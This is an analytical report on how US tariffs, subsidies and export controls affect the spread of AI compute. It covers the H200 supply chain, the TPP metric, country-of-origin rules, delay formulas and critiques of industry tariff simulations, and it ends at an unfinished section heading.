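# Tariffs, subsidies and the spread of AI compute, and how goods get round trade barriers through third countries

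## AI chips, their supply chain and the trade measures applied to them

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. These chips are called accelerators because they perform the matrix multiplications inside an AI model far faster than an ordinary processor can. Buyers order them by the thousand and mount them in servers housed in data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers and reports that the computing performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The largest, Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, held 200,000 chips in March 2025, and its hardware cost about $7 billion.

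Governments tax AI chips at the border, pay firms to build chip plants and data centres, and forbid some sales abroad. These measures may slow the diffusion of compute, meaning its growth and spread across countries, firms and users. Whether they do depends largely on leakage, the part of a measure's intended effect that is lost through other routes. A trader can send goods through a third country so that they appear to come from there, a manufacturer can move a factory, and a user can rent chips abroad over a network without importing anything. Which of these routes are open depends on where the chips come from and on how customs and licensing officials classify them.

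### One accelerator from design to data centre

One example of an AI chip is the H200, an accelerator announced in November 2023 by Nvidia, the American company that leads this market. Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers, most of them in the United States, describe the circuit in a set of files, which Nvidia sends to the manufacturer electronically, so this step does not pass through customs.

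TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, then prints the circuit onto silicon wafers and cuts them into dies. The H200 contains one logic die, the GH100, which does the calculating. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, to feed it data quickly. This memory comes mainly from South Korea, where SK Hynix makes it. Each H200 has six stacks, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The stacks go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, in which TSMC sets the logic die and the memory side by side on a thin slab of silicon with very dense wiring to make a working accelerator. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, then put four or eight accelerators on a board and build the board into a server, often in Taiwan or Mexico. The server goes to a data centre, most likely in the United States, which had about three-quarters of the computing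 performance in the data that Pilz and colleagues gathered.

On this route the hardware crosses three borders: memory goes from South Korea to Taiwan, packaged accelerators from Taiwan to Mexico, and servers from Mexico to the United States. If the server maker works in Taiwan, there are only two crossings. Counting the Dutch machines and Japanese materials that TSMC uses would bring the total well above three. Until recently the number of crossings had little effect on cost, because the signatories of the 1996 Information Technology Agreement had abolished their ordinary duties on semiconductors and computers.

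An H200 for a Chinese buyer takes an odder route. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes how the chip leaves its factory abroad, enters the United States, undergoes a security test, receives an export licence and only then goes to China. Counting the memory, that is again three border crossings, and the stop in the United States adds nothing to the chip.

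The United States is therefore strong at the start and end of the chain but weak in the middle. The Commerce Secretary found in December 2025 that the country consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires, according to the Federal Register proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Those figures cover all kinds of chips, including those in cars and washing machines, so they are only a rough guide to accelerators.

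### Four measures: who pays and who decides

An import tariff is a tax on goods entering a country, usually set as a percentage of their value. The importer pays it to the customs service, so a 25% tariff on a $1 million shipment costs the importer $250,000. The importer may then raise its prices, and economists call the share of the tariff that reaches buyers pass-through. In the United States, Congress holds the power to set tariffs but has delegated much of it to the executive by statute. Two of these statutes matter most for chips. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the President to adjust imports of a product, through tariffs or negotiated agreements, if the Commerce Department investigates and finds that those imports threaten national security. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative, after an investigation, to impose tariffs or other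 restrictions in response to foreign government practices that are unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden US commerce.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government or public body that confers a benefit, such as a grant, a cheap loan or a tax the state chooses not to collect. Taxpayers bear the cost. A legislature usually votes the money, and an agency picks the recipients or, for a tax credit, checks that firms meet the conditions. Tariff relief can act as a subsidy too, because a firm exempt from a duty that its rivals must pay gains a benefit worth as much as the duty. The Commerce Secretary recommended that any broader chip tariff come with a "tariff offset program", which would give preferential tariff treatment to companies that invest in American chip production.

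An export levy is a charge on goods sold to a foreign buyer, whatever its legal form. The seller pays its own government and recovers what it can through the price. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The fee then took the form of an import tariff, which customs officers can collect because each chip has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China. An importer that re-exports goods can normally claim back almost all the duty, a refund known as drawback, but President Trump ruled out drawback for this tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the fee became an import tariff, although the President's formal justification was national security.

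An export control forbids a sale abroad or requires a licence for it, without imposing a tax. The exporter loses the sale or bears the cost of qualifying for a licence, and the foreign buyer waits, goes without or looks elsewhere. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, decides on licences together with other agencies that review applications. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to send H200 chips to China or Macau, but kept the licence requirement. Officials had presumed that they would deny these applications. From 15 January 2026 they judged them case by case, provided that the exporter could certify, among other things, that American customers would suffer no delay and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested a sample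 of the chips. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

Levies and controls differ greatly for a government that wants to limit who has compute. A buyer who values the chips enough will pay a 25% levy, but a buyer who is refused a licence can't pay to overcome the refusal and can only evade the control or use substitutes.

### Total processing performance

Both tariffs and controls need a test for which chips they cover, and names will not do, because a manufacturer can rename a chip in an afternoon. US officials use total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is:

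TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts these as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts twice as much as one on 8-bit numbers. Officials add up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, and where number formats give different results, they use the highest.

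Nvidia (2023) advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H200 on 16-bit numbers, but a footnote says this is "with sparsity", a technique that skips multiplications by zero. TPP counts only dense calculation, and Nvidia says the same figures for the H200's predecessor, the H100, fall by half without sparsity. Halving 1,979 gives 989.5. The advertised number already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so the TPP is 989.5 multiplied by the bit length of 16, or 15,832. The 8-bit figure, 3,958, gives the same result. The South China Morning Post reported that analysts at Bernstein Research also put the H200 at 15,832.

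Without the rule about sparsity, officials would use the advertised figure and the H200 would score 31,664, far above the ceiling of 21,000 under which BIS now considers licences for China.

TPP measures arithmetic performance and leaves out memory. The H100 and the H200 carry the same logic die and so have the same TPP in their main server versions, but the H200's memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35, which makes it better for running trained models. American officials have therefore paired TPP with a limit on memory bandwidth, both in the chip tariff and in the January licensing rule. TPP is convenient because it can be added up across machines. One trigger in the licensing rule of November 2026 is a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*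 (2026) explains. That works out to 758 H200s, or about 95 servers.

### Country of origin

Many tariffs depend on a good's country of origin, which is the country that the law treats as having made it and not necessarily the one it was last shipped from. When a good was made in several countries, American customs officers determine where the last "substantial transformation" took place, meaning where processing last produced a new and different article with a distinctive name, character or use. The wording goes back to a 1908 Supreme Court case. Anheuser-Busch had imported corks from Spain, cleaned and coated them before bottling its beer, and argued that it had manufactured something new, but the Court held that the treated corks were still corks.

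An AI chip's country of origin can be hard to determine. Suppose that one firm fabricates a die in Taiwan, another packages it in Malaysia and a third builds it into a server in Mexico. A lawyer could argue for any of the three countries. The case for Taiwan is that the die already contains the whole circuit and fabrication is by far the hardest step. The case for Malaysia is that nobody can use a bare die, which becomes an accelerator, with a part number and a market, only after packaging. The case for Mexico is that a server is a different article from a chip, with its own name and tariff code. However, assembling the server may only involve fitting finished boards into a case, and customs officers have often found simple assembly too slight to confer origin. Authorities have disagreed even about the chip alone. American customs rulings have often looked to the place of assembly and packaging,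 while the European Community decided in 1989 that wafer processing determines origin.

The US Trade Representative proposed new Section 301 tariffs on 25 November 2026. *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs*, from the law firm Hunton, lists a main rate of 15% for Taiwan, including ordinary duty, and 18% for Malaysia. Mexico was also under investigation, but the Trade Representative has made no finding against it so far, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *USTR Proposes New Tariffs Following Section 301 Investigations Into Manufacturing Overcapacity* (2026). The same electronics, if not on an exemption list, could therefore be charged 15%, 18% or nothing under these proposals, depending on which step an official decides transformed the product and so determines its country of origin.

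The test also separates honest from dishonest responses to a tariff. A firm that moves real packaging work to a country that faces a lower tariff has lawfully relocated production, while one that sends finished chips there for new labels has transshipped them without changing their origin. Customs officers could judge a good deal of light processing either way, and trade statistics rarely show how much work a factory did.

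A government can avoid the problem by taxing chips according to their specifications instead of their origin. The Section 232 chip tariff of January 2026 applies to chips from all countries that fall within certain ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, and to servers containing them, so importers can't avoid it by routing the chips through a third country or installing them in a server. Origin may matter again, however, because the United States has reached framework agreements with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan that could reduce their exposure to later chip tariffs in return for investment, according to JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026). If tariffs differ by country, the United States will need rules for deciding which country a chip comes from, and White & Case's lawyers observed in January that negotiators had not fully settled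 the origin provisions.

### What "slowing diffusion" can mean

Saying that a trade measure slows the diffusion of compute can mean that the world's compute grows more slowly, that one country ends up with a smaller share of it, or that a particular actor reaches a given amount later. A measure can have one of these effects without the others.

Slower growth of the world's compute requires that fewer chips get made or that they stand idle. If a tariff in one country merely sends the same chips to data centres in another, the world total does not move. Nor is it clear that the price of chips is what holds the total back. Pilz and colleagues project that, on past trends, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. They consider the chips and the money attainable and the power the likeliest obstacle. Where electricity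 is the bottleneck, dearer chips would change less than their price suggests. (Their growth rate describes the leading systems, and their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so it is at best a proxy for the total.)

The January licensing rule is an attempt to change countries' shares of compute without changing the total. An exporter must certify that its shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If nobody else bought that chip, China and Macau could receive at most a third of the supply. BIS said the purpose was to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Shares are hard to measure, though. Pilz and colleagues put China's share at 15% of the performance in their data, but they counted machines by location, and a company in one country can rent machines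 in another.

If the concern is when a company or government will be able to train a system of a certain power, the effect that matters is delay. If an actor's compute grows by a factor *g* each year and a measure makes it *k* times smaller than it would have been, the actor reaches any given level ln *k* / ln *g* years later. With *g* at 2.5, a measure that halves an actor's compute delays it by nine months, and one that removes a fifth delays it by about three. The delay stays the same as long as growth resumes at the old pace. If a measure lowers the growth rate itself, the delay grows with time. With *g* at 2.2 instead of 2.5, the actor is five months late in reaching ten times its starting compute and ten months late in reaching a hundred times.

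## Theory and simulations of what a tariff does to the amount of compute

A tariff raises the price of compute, so buyers get less of it. How much less depends on four quantities: the tariff rate, *t*; the taxed share, *s*; pass-through, *p*; and the price elasticity of demand, *e*. The taxed share is the fraction of a data centre's cost spent on goods the tariff covers, which excludes costs such as electricians' wages. The elasticity measures how strongly buyers react to price. At an elasticity of 1, a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by about 1%.

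### From a tariff to a delay

Suppose a company plans a $1 billion data centre, and $624 million of that will go on imported servers, storage and networking equipment. A 25% tariff on this hardware comes to $156 million. If the sellers pass on all of it, the data centre costs 15.6% more, and that percentage is the effective tariff rate. A company that sticks to its budget of $1 billion can now build only 1/1.156 of what it planned, or 86.5%. An elasticity of 1 describes exactly this buyer, who spends the same sum whatever the price. In general:

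compute with the tariff ÷ compute without it = (1 + *stp*)^(−*e*)

In the delay formula introduced earlier, ln *k* / ln *g*, the factor *k* by which compute shrinks is now (1 + *stp*)^*e*, so:

delay in years = *e* × ln(1 + *stp*) ÷ ln *g*

With *e* and *p* at 1 and *g* at 2.5, a 25% tariff delays the buyer by about 1.9 months. A 100% tariff cuts the buyer's compute by 38%, but growth at this rate makes up the loss in 6.4 months.

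The taxed share of 62.4% comes from *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), by Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies. Wagener multiplies IT equipment's estimated share of data-centre spending in 2024 (78%) by the estimated share of such equipment that the United States imports (80%, the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70–90%).

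Other figures give a lower share. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts only chips. It puts them at 54 cents of each dollar spent on data centres and says that the United States imports 60% of the semiconductors it uses. Multiplying the two gives a taxed share of 32%, which shortens the delays to 1.0 month for a 25% tariff and 3.7 months for a 100% tariff. The 60% is an average for all chips, though, and is probably too low for accelerators. The higher share is the better guide if customs officers tax the full value of each server. For now, *s* is close to zero for most American data centres because the chip tariff of January 2026 exempts them, though officials were reviewing that exemption in August, according to The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does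 not currently touch*.

### Other growth rates and elasticities

The newest estimates of *g* barely change these results. *AI chips*, a data page from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A November 2026 estimate has compute capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year. With *g* at 2.6, the delay is 1.8 months for a 25% tariff and 6.1 months for a 100% tariff.

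Averaging over a longer period gives faster growth and so shorter delays. Epoch AI also estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which gives delays of 1.5 and 4.9 months, but that average includes the 2023 surge, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, although they are not statistically significant. If growth fell to 2-fold a year for reasons other than the tariffs, such as a shortage of electricity, the same tariffs would cause delays of 2.5 and 8.4 months.

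The elasticity matters more, since the delay is proportional to it. The table keeps *s* at 0.624, *p* at 1 and *g* at 2.5.

| Elasticity | Compute lost, 25% tariff | Delay, 25% tariff | Compute lost, 100% tariff | Delay, 100% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.9 months | 22% | 3.2 months |
| 1 | 13% | 1.9 months | 38% | 6.4 months |
| 1.5 | 20% | 2.8 months | 52% | 9.5 months |
| 2 | 25% | 3.8 months | 62% | 12.7 months |

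Elasticity estimates for related goods are a little above 1. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, uses 1.15 for information and communications technology (ICT) in *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), and cites a study that found 1.3. These figures cover phones and office computers as well as servers, and buyers of accelerators may behave differently. A company that believes its survival depends on training the next model will cut almost anything else before chips, so its elasticity is probably well below 1. A developer who borrows to build a data centre and rent it out has a thinner margin and may drop the project altogether.

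The formula also overstates the delay in the first years. A tariff applies to new purchases, not to installed chips, so the stock of compute falls behind only gradually. Suppose the stock would grow 2.5-fold a year without the tariff, buyers purchase 13.5% less from the day it starts, and nobody retires old chips. After one year the stock is 8% smaller than it would have been, a delay of 1.1 months. After two years it is 11% smaller, a delay of 1.6 months. The delay reaches the full 1.9 months only when nearly all the chips in use were bought after the tariff began.

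### One delay or slower growth

A constant 25% tariff raises the cost of compute once, relative to what it would have been, so the buyer is 1.9 months behind where it would have been without the tariff in both the third year and the tenth. To slow the growth of compute, a government has to raise its cost further above what it would otherwise have been every year, by a larger amount each time.

Take a government that wants to cut growth from 2.5-fold to 2-fold a year. After *n* years, compute must be (2/2.5)^*n* of what it would have been. With *e* and *p* at 1, the cost of a data centre must then be 1.25^*n* times as high, and the tariff that achieves this is:

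*t* = (1.25^*n* − 1) ÷ *s*

With *s* at 0.624, the tariff comes to about 40% in year 1, 153% in year 3 and 329% in year 5. By then an importer would owe customs more than three times what the servers cost, and smuggling them or declaring a false value would be very profitable. The calculation leaves out this leakage and assumes that the government's successors keep raising the rate.

The price of compute has been falling fast. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year while their performance rose 2.5-fold, so the price per unit of compute fell by about 24% a year. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate that 16-bit performance doubles every 1.43 years and release prices every 5.03 years, which implies that the price per unit of performance falls by about 29%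 a year. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

If the price of a unit of compute fell 24% a year, it would return to its pre-tariff level about six months after a 25% tariff. It would still be 15.6% higher than without the tariff, so the delay would remain. Under the escalating tariff, which raises costs by a quarter each year, buyers would still pay about 5% less per unit of compute than the year before, if the whole data centre gets cheaper at the same pace as its hardware. Compute would keep doubling because spending on the leading systems has been growing 1.9-fold a year.

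### When chips are scarce

All this assumes that buyers could have had more chips if prices had been lower. Suppose instead that factories are already selling everything they can make. If every country then imposed the same tariff at once, neither the number of chips nor the most that buyers would pay for that number would change in the short run. Sellers who had been charging this maximum would have to absorb the tariff or leave chips unsold, so pass-through and the delay would both be zero. Sellers who had been charging less and making customers wait could pass the tariff on, which would shorten the queue, but they would still sell every chip.

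CCIA assumes pass-through close to 100% because the supply chain is so concentrated and American buyers have no domestic alternative. That is a good reason to think buyers won't switch suppliers, but not that sellers can raise the price by the full tariff. A seller with market power who could charge 15% more without losing sales would probably have done so already. Sellers also have room to absorb some of the tariff, as CCIA cites Nvidia's gross margin of 75% in its 2025 financial year.

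Some evidence suggests that chips are scarce now. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run trained models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) that users request grows roughly tenfold. The estimates are rough. Epoch AI put demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second and the capacity of Nvidia's latest generation of chips at 500 million to 20 billion, depending on the length of the requests. A shortage is therefore plausible for long requests, such as those from software agents, but less so for short ones.

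Scarcity does not last forever. TSMC and the makers of high-bandwidth memory decide on new plants based on expected profits, and a tariff that reduces their customers' margins could eventually lead them to build less. Plants take years to complete, so profits would fall long before the quantity of chips did. The simple formula therefore describes the long run better than the first year or two.

### When one country taxes alone

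A seller facing a tariff in one country can send chips to another. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so an American tariff would affect most of the market but leave sellers with buyers in other countries.

A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine. The assumptions are that world output of chips is fixed, that demand has an elasticity of 1 everywhere, that sellers charge the same pre-tax price everywhere, and that hardware makes up 62.4% of the cost of a data centre in every country. If the United States alone imposes a 25% tariff, sellers cut their pre-tax price by about 15%, because at the old price Americans would buy fewer chips and some would go unsold. The cost of an American data centre therefore rises by about 4%, rather than the 15.6% it would rise if sellers kept the old price. American compute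 falls by 4%, which delays the United States by about two weeks, and compute in the rest of the world rises by 10%. The world total stays the same, but the American share falls from 72% to 69%.

Companies can also move the data centre. CCIA lists Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf as alternatives, since the large cloud companies already have campuses there. This puts a ceiling on what a tariff can cost a mobile firm. If building in Canada costs 5% more than building at home did before the tariff, a firm that is free to move will never pay more than 5% extra. Its delay is at most 0.6 months, whether the tariff is 25% or 100%. The firm's engineers can work on the Canadian machines over a network, so it loses little by having them abroad. (Rerouting servers through a country with a lower tariff helps the firm in a similar way, by lowering *t* and leaving the data centre where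 it was.)

Not every firm can move its data centres abroad. A site needs electricity, permits and fast connections, and some customers insist that their data stay in the country. But an American tariff that pushed data centres abroad would have little effect on the world's total compute and would reduce the American share, which is the opposite of what the government says it wants.

### Tariffs and quotas

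A government that wants to limit the amount of compute could also set the amount directly. Martin Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the classic paper on choosing between a tax and a quota, shows that the two have the same effect when the government knows everyone's costs, because for every quota there is a tax that leads people to choose the same quantity. When the government is uncertain about costs, a tax may lead to a quantity far from the target, while a quota may lead to a ruinous price.

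Which mistake is worse depends on the shape of two curves. One gives the marginal benefit of the regulated activity and the other its marginal cost. Weitzman's expression for the advantage of a tax over a quota is:

Δ = σ² (*B*″ + *C*″) ÷ 2(*C*″)²

Here σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, *C*″ is the slope of the marginal cost curve, and *B*″ is the slope of the marginal benefit curve, which is normally negative. The tax is better when Δ is positive, which happens when the benefit curve is flatter than the cost curve. The quota is better when the benefit curve is steeper, because a small error in quantity then does great harm.

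For AI, the regulated activity is withholding compute. The benefit is whatever the government hopes to gain by withholding it, and the cost is what buyers lose by going without. If the danger begins at a particular threshold, such as the amount of compute a rival needs to train a certain system, the benefit curve is steep near that threshold and, by Weitzman's argument, a quota works better than a tax. If each additional chip adds a little to the risk, the curve is flat and a tax works better. A tax also better suits a government that mainly wants revenue or a modest push towards domestic production.

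Uncertainty about costs is large enough that a government using a tariff could miss its target for compute by a wide margin. In the table above, a 25% tariff cuts compute by 7% to 25%, depending on the elasticity. A quota would fix the amount of compute but leave the price uncertain. If the government capped growth in compute at 2-fold a year when it would otherwise have been 2.5-fold, after five years the shortage would push the cost of a data centre to about three times its normal level with an elasticity of 1, and to more than nine times with an elasticity of 0.5.

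Economists often prefer a tax for pollutants that build up over decades, because one year's emissions hardly change the total and a mistake is easy to correct later. AI compute also builds up, but with sales growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the stock at any time is less than a year old. A mistake in a single year is therefore serious, and the case for a tax is weaker than it is for carbon dioxide.

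The January 2026 licensing rule for China limits quantity by capping shipments. For imports, the Commerce Department has been considering a mix of a tariff and a quantity limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, which draws on reporting by Politico, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours letting each company import chips duty-free up to a volume tied to its committed American production. Taiwan's trade agreement already works similarly. A company can import chips without the tariff up to 2.5 times its current American capacity while it is building plants there, and up to 1.5 times once it has finished them.

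Such a scheme limits only the duty-free volume. A company that needs more chips can pay the tariff on the excess, so scarcity can't raise the price by more than the tariff, and total imports can keep growing. Under a plain tariff the Treasury collects money on every chip, whereas this scheme gives companies with large allowances an advantage over those without them.

### What the simulations assume

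Wagener's June 2026 simulation for CCIA starts from a McKinsey projection of $2.7 trillion in American data-centre spending from 2025 to 2030. It assigns five-sixths of this, $2.25 trillion, to 2026–2030. It assumes that the government ends the exemption for data centres and applies a 25% tariff to both chips and servers. If nobody changed their plans, the tariff would cost $351 billion over those five years.

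He then assumes a different response for each group of builders. The large cloud companies, which pay from their own cash, account for about 60% of the spending, and he expects 10% of their plans to slip past 2030 or move abroad. Specialist developers that rely on debt account for 30%, and he expects them to cancel, delay or move 40% of their plans. He assumes 20% for the remaining tenth of the market. The weighted average is 20%, or $450 billion of investment, which gives the headline figure of $90 billion a year. CCIA estimates the loss at 0.29% of GDP, with about 243,000 jobs at risk.

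In the formula, losing 20% of compute to a 15.6% cost increase implies an elasticity of about 1.5 and a delay of just under three months. That isn't absurd, but it follows from the percentages Wagener assigned to each group, for which he offers little evidence. He argues that for the debt-financed developers, a 15.6% cost increase would use up nearly the whole return on equity, typically 11 to 19%, but this compares a one-time cost with a yearly return. Borrowing does magnify the damage, however. If owners put up 30% of the cost and lenders won't lend more, the owners have to increase their contribution by about half.

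CCIA's milder scenarios don't fit this account well. If projects fail when a tax passes some threshold, small taxes should do little harm per percentage point. But a 10% tariff, with an effective rate of 6.2%, still removes 10% of the investment, which is a larger loss per point of tax than at the full rate. A 25% tariff that exempted servers would have an effective rate of about 4.7% and cost $36 billion a year.

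CCIA also adds together investment that is cancelled, delayed or moved abroad, without saying how much belongs to each. The split matters for the diffusion of compute because cancelled projects reduce the world's compute, delayed ones reduce it for a while, and those that move to Canada leave it unchanged. The estimate of American losses also depends on the split, because CCIA counts the design margins of companies such as Nvidia as lost output, although Nvidia earns its margin on a chip in Ireland just as it does on one in Virginia.

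In October CCIA doubled its estimate. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) puts about $900 billion of investment from 2027 to 2031 at risk, or $180 billion a year, along with 0.56% of GDP and 474,000 jobs. The effective tariff rate is still 15.6%. The estimate rose because of a larger investment base, a later window and updated figures for GDP and the labour force. If the share at risk is still a fifth, planned investment must have risen to about $4.5 trillion. The doubling reflects how much companies now intend to build and adds no evidence about how they would respond to a tariff.

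In the October update, CCIA reports that the number of digital processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025 while their average value rose three and a half times, and warns that taxing ever more expensive servers would set off a price spiral. But a server's value is a poor measure of the price of compute. Servers in 2025 held far more powerful chips than those in 2019, and the price per unit of compute fell throughout the period. CCIA also says that critical inputs are in short supply. If so, sellers would absorb part of the tariff in their margins, and investment would fall by less than a model with full pass-through suggests.

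CCIA has an obvious interest in the result. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which would pay much of the tariff, and it asks the government to keep and widen the exemption. The CSIS brief isn't fully independent either, since it acknowledges support from CCIA. CSIS estimates that a 100% tariff on all chips and products containing them would add about $1.4 trillion to the cost of the $2.7 trillion build-out. It seems to have applied the tariff to every chip in the data centres. If, as CSIS itself assumes, 60% of the chips are imported, the extra cost would be closer to $0.9 trillion. CSIS finds that exempting loose chips but not servers would reduce the burden by only about 20%, because most imported chips arrive inside other products. An exemption for firms that commit to manufacturing in the United States would remove nearly all of the burden.

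ITIF's model has no declared link to CCIA, although ITIF also wants the chip tariffs abolished. The model subtracts the existing average duty of 2.4% from a 25% tariff and treats the remaining 22.6% as a rise in the price of ICT goods. With an elasticity of 1.15, purchases fall by 26%, or $12.5 billion a year. This reduces the country's stock of ICT capital by 3.2% and first-year GDP growth by 0.19%. By the tenth year the annual loss reaches 0.60%.

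ITIF's calculation is less informative about AI compute than its title might suggest. A 22.6% increase in the price of chips raises the price of a laptop or a server by less than 22.6%, since chips are only part of the cost, and ignoring this makes the estimated effect too large. The model starts from $48.1 billion of semiconductor imports, which makes the estimated effect too small because it leaves out servers. Taiwan alone sent the United States $86 billion worth of servers in 2025. These two errors may not cancel out. ITIF also multiplies the elasticity by the price change, whereas the constant-elasticity formula gives a fall of 21% for the same inputs.

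At the low end, the American Action Forum, also a Washington think tank, estimates that a 25% semiconductor tariff would raise American costs by $4 billion to $8 billion a year after offsets, trade deals and exemptions. The comparable CCIA figure is about $70 billion a year, since its $90 billion measures lost investment rather than costs to buyers. Nearly all of the gap comes from what each assumes the government will exempt, and much less from how each models demand.

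### Less compute and slower AI progress

A tariff may delay AI capabilities by less than it delays compute, because developers also improve their algorithms and so get more out of each chip. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. If that continued regardless of a tariff, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. A 25% tariff would then delay a given capability by 0.9 months and a 100% tariff by 2.9 months, less than half the delay in compute.

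Whether algorithmic progress would continue with less compute is disputed, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, that went into Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. He estimated how much compute the inventors of each had used in their published experiments, then worked out how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. Limiting researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting them to eight H100 chips.

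A tariff would do little to slow algorithmic progress, because a laboratory that loses 13% or even 38% of its chips can still run most of the experiments in Barnett's catalogue. Barnett concludes that American export controls are also unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

His method probably understates what research requires, though. It leaves out failed experiments, the earlier work an innovation built on, and later tests at full scale, and it can't account for what closed laboratories do. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would design experiments that need less compute. The compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s.

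Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, are much less optimistic. They study the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of the longest tasks an AI system can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need for it. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and the time horizon grows in proportion to growth in compute. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, the model predicts that systems able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability will arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests.

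On this view, a fixed tariff would still set AI back by only a few months, but slower growth in compute would matter much more. If a government cut the growth of compute from 2.5-fold to 2-fold a year, the growth of the time horizon would slow by about a quarter, so a horizon that had been doubling every six months would double every eight. The evidence that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute is thin. Both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, but so did much else in the industry, so it is hard to tell from the trend alone what caused what. Whitfill and colleagues describe their additional experimental evidence as limited. Their model also assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development through software alone.

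*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how long international limits on AI could last, uses a model that allows for such feedback. Capability advances at a rate equal to the productivity of research multiplied by the square root of the compute devoted to it, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Productivity rises tenfold between an AI that can automate coding and one that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. With compute doubling every six months, getting from the first to the second takes about 18 months, and the second half of that progress takes only three. If a 25% tariff removed 13.5% of research compute from the start and nothing else changed, the transition would take about 18.8 months under the same equations. If 38% were removed, it would take nearly 21. The square root is an assumption, so these numbers are illustrations of the mechanism,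 not forecasts.

A tariff might affect the companies at the frontier even less than this. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole, and that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top laboratories. As long as that is so, a well-funded laboratory can outbid others for the chips that remain. Universities, smaller companies and ordinary cloud customers then face the shortage, and the leading models are released more or less on time.

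## What the chip tariffs of 2025 and 2026 taxed and exempted

The United States has raised tariffs on most imports since early 2025 but has exempted nearly all AI chips and servers. When President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, under a 1977 law on economic emergencies, he exempted semiconductors. Nine days later he also exempted servers and other computers.

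Semiconductors from China are the main exception. They have been taxed at 50% under Section 301 since 1 January 2025, double the rate set in 2018, according to Mondaq's *Blank Slate Or Bargaining Chip?*. The tariff covers 18 customs categories, from purified silicon to finished integrated circuits. In December 2025 the Trade Representative added another tariff on the same goods but set it at zero until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a rate he has yet to announce. Neither tariff has much effect on American AI compute, because American data centres get their leading accelerators mainly from Taiwan. The 50% rate also applies only to loose chips and materials, so a Chinese power chip inside a Mexican server is not subject to it.

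### Which chips the January 2026 tariff covers

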